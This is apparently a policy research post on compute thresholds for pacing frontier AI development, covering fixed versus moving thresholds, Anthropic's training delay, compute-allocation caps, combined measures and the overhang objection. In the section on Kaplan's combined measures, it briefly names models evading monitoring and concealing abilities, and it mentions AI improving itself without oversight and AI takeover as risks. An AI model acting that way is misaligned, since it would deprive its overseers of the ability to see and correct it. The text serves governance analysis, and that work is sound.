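Two labs could also take turns setting the record, each justifying its run by saying that the other moved last. Both would break the largest-run rule every time, but they could still meet a looser standard based on Amodei's 2022 remark about models "way bigger" than those of other organisations. If each new run used 50% more compute than the other lab's latest, the record would rise 11-fold in six runs without either lab building a model way bigger than its rival's latest.

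### Definitions from 2023

In 2023, three prominent documents defined their scope by comparison with existing models, and each used a different reference point.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was the best model at the time, and the letter used it as a fixed standard. If one lab had broken the pause, the limit for the others would still have been GPT-4.

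The letter asked for a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, but the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) described it as a pause on models *larger* than GPT-4. The institute said that most researchers considered total training compute a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Over six months, the two limits would have been similar. If methods improve sixfold a year, a lab could have matched GPT-4 with about 40% of its compute by the end of the pause. After three years it would have needed less than 0.5%, and a ban on larger models would have done little to stop labs from training more powerful ones. OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's training compute secret, so other labs would have had to guess the limit.

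On 21 July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the announcement was unusual for explicitly targeting frontier models. The companies promised to have their models tested for dangerous capabilities, protect the weights from theft, and publish reports on what each model could do. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), these promises applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as part of that frontier.

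CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this left out any system no more capable than GPT-4, and probably narrower systems too. The word "current" is also ambiguous. It could mean July 2023, as the list of names suggests, or the day a company releases its model. Under the second meaning, the threshold rises with each more powerful release. Once one company had released a model well beyond GPT-4, a rival could release an equally powerful one without testing it, and a lab that always stayed just behind the leader would never have had any duties.

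The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced on 12 September that eight more companies had joined. For them, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. This was probably because the new group included firms such as Adobe and IBM, which weren't competing to build the most capable general model, so the July definition might never have applied to them. The new definition depends only on a company's own models, and the company knows how good those are. It makes sense as a trigger for testing, though it would be very strict as a limit on training because no company could ever improve on its best model.

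### How many models each kind of threshold covers

Unlike a restrained lab, regulators choosing between a fixed and a moving threshold worry about how many models they will have to examine. Kumar and Manning forecast that number up to 2028 by modelling the growth of training compute and how developers divide it between the largest model and the rest.

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold rises quickly. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶ (90% intervals). Each year adds more models than the one before. If the record grows fivefold a year, a threshold equal to today's record will be 1/125 of the record in three years, and every model between the two will count.

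They compare this with "frontier-connected thresholds". In their example, a regulator notes the largest existing model every three months, and any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of that model's compute must meet extra reporting requirements. The median forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year will meet this threshold from 2025 to 2028, with almost no growth in the yearly count. They also modelled a narrower band, down to about a third of the largest model's compute, and a wider one, down to about a thirtieth.

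Epoch AI found the same pattern in a separate forecast. It believed that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating from past trends, it projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, with a range of 61 to 528 for 2030 depending on how investment develops. The number of models released each year with more than a tenth of the record compute would reach only 11 by 2030. This figure may be lower than Kumar and Manning's because Epoch counts only models that it considers notable.

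Both forecasts for 10²⁶ FLOP may be too high, because they date from spring 2025 and extrapolate from outside estimates of training compute. Extrapolating the usual trend would have put most of the 2026 Claude models above that threshold, but they were below it. Even if the forecasts are too high, the contrast between the two kinds of threshold holds, because it follows from the growth of the record.

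Having a steady number of models to examine is convenient for a regulator, but the level of risk can still change. If the record grows fivefold a year, then after three years a model could use 12 times as much compute as the original record and still fall below a threshold set at a tenth of the new one. The regulator keeps its workload manageable only by no longer examining models it would once have considered extreme.

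### Why a fixed number has to fall

A fixed number avoids all of this, because no rival can raise it. But as methods improve, the number has to fall to keep blocking the same models:

threshold after t years = (original threshold) / rᵗ

If the yearly efficiency gain, r, is 6, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP has to drop to 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year, 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two and 4.6 × 10²³ after three. The largest-run rule allows 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP after three years, about 27,000 times as much.

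Nesov's guesses about Anthropic's models give a recent example. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and later pretraining methods cut the compute needed to a third, a lab could now build an equally good model with 10²⁶ FLOP. A government that had set a limit of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to prevent models like Fable 5.0 would already have to lower it.

Anthropic's proposal to lower the legal threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP follows the same reasoning. According to IT之家, the company described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and it has recommended the lower figure since June 2026. Sam McCandlish said that relying on the higher figure alone could miss some capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation. If the compute needed to train a given model falls sixfold a year, a model that took 10²⁶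 operations when California adopted the law in September 2025 would take about 10²⁵ in December 2026. The lower figure therefore only roughly restores the original threshold, and it would need another tenfold cut in early 2028 to keep pace.

Lowering the threshold brings in more models. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, about twice as many exceed 10²⁵ FLOP as exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI concluded that regulators will either have to cope with large numbers of models or raise their thresholds over time. Raising them would keep the workload down but exempt increasingly capable models every year, so a regulator with a fixed staff can't use a single compute threshold both to limit its workload and to keep covering models of a given capability.

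A threshold that keeps falling also becomes harder to enforce. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 40% of their top speed, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, an equally capable model would need only about 150 chips after three years. Barnett warns that developers could then train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If efficiency keeps improving, he expects compute limits to become unworkable eventually, for example if a single consumer graphics chip could train such a model.

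The commenter backslashN saw Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, for much the same reason. A reply added that secret projects would be easier than the designers of such agreements had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov was less pessimistic because he thought the effect on agreements depended on how much compute the dangerous capabilities take. He added that even with the new methods, a model at the level of Fable 5.0 needs a run that few organisations could carry out unnoticed.

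Governments could also try to slow the efficiency gains themselves. Barnett thinks they would need some restrictions on AI research to hold AI development back for more than a few months. He notes that fairly few people can advance the frontier, which would make enforcement easier, but that restrictions on human researchers would do much less once AI systems could do the research.

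## Compute limits that do not rest on the largest run alone

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. Most of the proposals that followed involve compute but don't depend on which lab has done the largest run. Some would suit a single lab that wants to show restraint, while others work only if the whole industry adopts them.

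### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler address the weaknesses of training compute by using it mainly as an initial filter. Under their scheme, a developer whose run exceeds a threshold has to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results determine which safeguards it needs. A regulator could also require precautions on the basis of compute alone, as long as it could lift them if they proved unnecessary. Heim and Koessler concede that capability tests, risk estimates and effective compute all track risk more closely than training compute does. But an initial filter has to be inexpensive to apply and usable early, which rules out any measure that requires a finished model.

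A lab could use the same arrangement to check itself. It would set a compute threshold well below the record and carefully compare any model trained above that threshold with the best existing models. Suppose the record is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the lab's methods might be six times as efficient as the record-holder's. A run above 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could then pass the frontier. If the lab's estimate of the record might also be three times too high, the threshold should be about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

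An error in the threshold matters less here than under the largest-run rule, because a lab that sets it too low only does some unnecessary testing. Timing is a bigger weakness, because if the tests come after training, the lab may learn that it has passed the frontier only when it already has the model. Testing partway through the run, as Anthropic's 2023 policy required, would give some warning.

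Anthropic's proposal to lower the legal threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP also uses compute to select models for testing, since tests are no use if a capable model never undergoes them. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish also thinks regulators should look beyond the size of single runs and consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a 10²⁵-FLOP threshold could raise costs for smaller developers and so favour richer ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold is about 100 times lower than the roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs that leading models take. Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its frontier-advancing models had taken less than a tenth of that amount, so his comparison now looks weak. His point about costs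 is stronger, but McCandlish's proposal is for large developers, and a law limited to them would spare small companies.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

A lab can also limit when it does a large run. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no safety or security incident prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

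A lab can do this without estimating its rivals' compute. But Anthropic would get no credit for the delay under the largest-run rule, because the planned run is no smaller. If Vladimir Nesov's guess of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP is right, the run could well break the rule in January.

Anthropic kept selling its existing models and continued its research. However, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety-related work. If those employees made up a tenth of its research labour, Tadepalli's formula implies that progress would slow by about 6%.

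Because research continued during the delay, Anthropic loses less than six weeks of progress. If its methods become six times as efficient each year, a model trained in January would have taken 23% more compute to train six weeks earlier, in November. If better methods account for 56% of progress, as in the earlier calculation, a model that arrives six weeks late is only about two and a half weeks behind the trend.

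Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a much lower figure. His model of AI progress predicts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. He expects more from another Anthropic measure, an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable models.

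| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions, and they assume that companies keep observing the waiting period as AI takes over more of the research. But it makes sense that the waiting period would have a larger effect than the delay, because it applies to every new frontier model, whereas the delay happens once. The waiting period also limits AI's help with research, which METR thinks caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

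Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since losing six weeks could shrink a company's lead considerably and still make little difference to when anyone builds a dangerous model.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would be using its chips for post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would blow the whistle if the company were secretly racing ahead. Outsiders could verify the delay only if they knew how Anthropic was using its chips during those weeks.

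### Limiting the share of compute used for capabilities research

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to publish that information and then limit one part of the compute it covers. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, when, on what data, and whether the results fed into training. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

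They count work as capabilities work if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments on algorithms, preparing data, training better models, and running AI agents that help with any of these. The percentages in this table are their illustration of a company before and after a shift away from such work:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
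| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the company trains on the results | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers otherwise | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) estimates that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research) by a year. It says a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and proposes using the time to set up a longer-lasting policy. It does not claim much confidence in any particular detail.

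A rough calculation suggests that a year is plausible. Going from 66% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4, which in Tadepalli's formula roughly halves the pace of progress if research labour stays the same. But the cap is a percentage, so it allows more compute as the company buys chips. If total compute grows fourfold a year, 15% of the new total will equal 66% of the original total after about 13 months. The cap therefore has some of the same trouble as a record that keeps rising, except that the limit rises because of the company's own purchases rather than its rivals' training runs.

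Unlike the largest-run rule, a cap on the share of compute covers experiments, and a lab that wants to show restraint can follow it without knowing anything about its rivals. But it doesn't prevent record runs. By the earlier estimate, the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could have performed about 7.3 × 10²⁷ FP8 operations in 90 days, and 15% of that is 1.1 × 10²⁷. A lab could stop most of its experiments, use the whole allowance for one run, and advance the frontier while obeying the cap.

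A company could also relabel its capabilities research as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest way to prevent this would be to count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They propose a narrower definition so that companies can still use compute for safety and outsiders keep their access to models. That access spreads power and information about what the models can do. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than count capabilities work as harmless. They are less concerned with how the definition treats activities that take very little compute. That makes sense for a cap on compute, but a small experiment can still produce a valuable method.

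Dean and Larsen say their basic auditing scheme wouldn't withstand the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%. Their main worries include mislabelled work and research run on chips outside the company. They want companies to make these disclosures in documents that carry penalties for false statements, starting with the safety frameworks required by California's SB 53.

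Audited records would make other kinds of restraint more believable too. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on what goes into AI research needs them, including limits that don't mention compute. Without them, a company could promise to wait 14 days and meanwhile use its new model on unmonitored chips. Anthropic expects its own published compute allocation to shift if companies coordinate on pacing.

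Lifland prefers caps on research compute to the legislation Amodei favours. Amodei wants to block models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). His approach targets the danger more directly than a compute cap does, but someone has to judge whether the safety improvements are good enough. A compute cap is easier to audit, despite the arguments over classification.

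### Limiting methods as well as runs

Larsen and colleagues suggest limiting progress in pretraining methods along with the size or quality of pretraining runs. A lab that could not do larger runs or improve its pretraining methods could advance only through post-training.

A limit on methods would be much harder to enforce than one on large runs. A lab can test an idea with 10²² FLOP, which takes about 300 H100 chips one day at 40% of their top speed. In a large lab, such a test would be easy to miss without the detailed logs that Dean and Larsen want. Many improvements also work in more than one stage of training, so a lab could develop a better optimiser for reinforcement learning and later use it for pretraining. And researchers elsewhere would keep publishing new methods.

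A single lab could easily follow this rule by continuing to train its models the same way. But if its rivals' methods improved sixfold a year, it would need six times their compute after one year to keep up. The proposal therefore makes more sense as an industry standard. Larsen and colleagues would favour a limit on pretraining loss much more strongly if it also kept companies from stockpiling unused methods.

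### Kaplan's combination of measures

Kaplan starts from the outcome he most wants to avoid, which is AI improving itself without human oversight. No single number tells a lab how close it is to that, so he favours combining pretraining loss with a model's final capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and AI's contribution to AI research. These measures complement each other partly because a lab learns them at different times. The table includes training compute for comparison:

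| Measure | When a lab knows it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the run | Better methods |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | Gains from post-training |
| Final capability | After post-training | Abilities the tests don't cover |
| Ability to evade monitoring | After post-training | Abilities the model conceals |
| AI's contribution to research | After months of use | Progress from people or more compute |

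Anthropic already has a threshold for AI's contribution. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's policy sets two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than more compute or some other input, caused the speed-up. Cotra concluded from METR's report in early November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Days later, Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

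AI's contribution is hard to measure, as the wide range of METR's estimates shows, but it reflects what worries people in 2026 much better than the size of any training run does. Lorica argues that AI's share of the work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance.

A lab that uses several measures also has to decide whether to stop when only some of them pass their limits. Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's capability score by 15 points, which passes the capability limit, while its pretraining loss stays the same. The lab has to stop if passing any one limit is enough, but it can continue if the rule requires passing all of them. Under the all-limits rule, a lab could avoid stopping indefinitely by keeping its loss artificially high. The any-limit rule is much harder to manipulate, but one faulty test could halt a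 harmless project.

### The overhang objection

All of these limits can create an overhang, meaning unused means of progress that build up under a limit and can be used quickly when it ends. Larsen and colleagues describe how a limit on pretraining would do this. Companies would go on finding better methods without using them in large runs. Someone could leak or steal the methods, which would speed up other developers. If the limit ended, or a company broke it, progress could quickly return close to its original path. A cap on research compute leaves chips that a company can switch back to research, and a waiting period leaves finished models ready for use.

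In an invented example, the best models gain 14 points a year on Epoch's capability index, but only 7 when pretraining does not advance, in line with Ivanov's estimate for open models. Governments stop new pretraining for a year and then lift the limit all at once. Four months later, the labs' models are as capable as they would have been without the limit.

| Gain over the starting level | Month reached without the limit | Month reached with it | Time gained |
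|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 6 | 12 | 6 months |
| 10 points | 8.6 | 13.0 | 4.5 months |
| 14 points | 12 | 14.4 | 2.4 months |
| 18.7 points | 16 | 16 | none |

During those four months, models improve at 35 points a year, 2.5 times the usual pace. People have six extra months before models gain 7 points, but models then go from 7 to 18.7 points in four months instead of ten.

Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress later does more harm than the extra time did good. That depends on which safety work is most urgent. Some work, such as securing data centres or training auditors, mostly needs time, which the limit provides. Research that needs experiments on the newest models suffers, because researchers have much less time with each generation before the next.

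How a limit ends matters a great deal. If the labs in the example had returned to their normal pace of 14 points a year after month 12, without the burst, they would have stayed six months behind the original path. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later in a worse position, but he sees pacing as a way to adjust the speed according to how well society is coping. A limit therefore answers the overhang objection well if a government can lift it in stages, but not if it is voluntary and collapses as soon as one company defects. A voluntary limit that collapses this way may be worse than no limit if the time it bought went unused.

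### Whether limiting scale also slows better methods

The best argument for compute limits is that they may slow algorithmic progress too, because some improvements help only in large runs. Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small.

The Transformer's advantage over older designs suggests how large this effect could be. If the advantage grows with compute to the power of 0.28, as Gundlach and colleagues' fits imply, a limit that cut every run's compute by a factor of 100 would also cut the advantage by a factor of 3.6. Labs' effective compute, measured against the older design, would then fall by a factor of 360 instead of 100.

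The main evidence against relying on a compute cap is that Claude models advanced the frontier in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so an industry-wide cap at that level would not have prevented them. But 10²⁶ is five times GPT-4's estimated training compute. These models show that methods can improve quickly without runs above 10²⁶, but they are much weaker evidence of what labs could achieve if nobody could exceed 10²⁴.

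Some of the gains in smaller models may also have depended on a larger run. In the thread begun by backslashN, Nesov suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 might have come partly from distilling Mythos 5, a larger model. If so, a cap on every lab's largest run would have prevented Mythos 5 and weakened Opus 4.8 as well. This is a guess, and Anthropic hasn't said how it trained Opus 4.8.

An industry-wide cap near the size of today's largest runs would probably slow progress on training methods very little. A cap 100 times lower would probably slow it a good deal, but many more organisations could afford runs of that size, so inspectors would have far more computing clusters to monitor. backslashN's worry about monitoring applies especially to Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal for an international agreement. Plan A would make new training methods public, on the assumption that inspectors could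 monitor every cluster large enough to use them.
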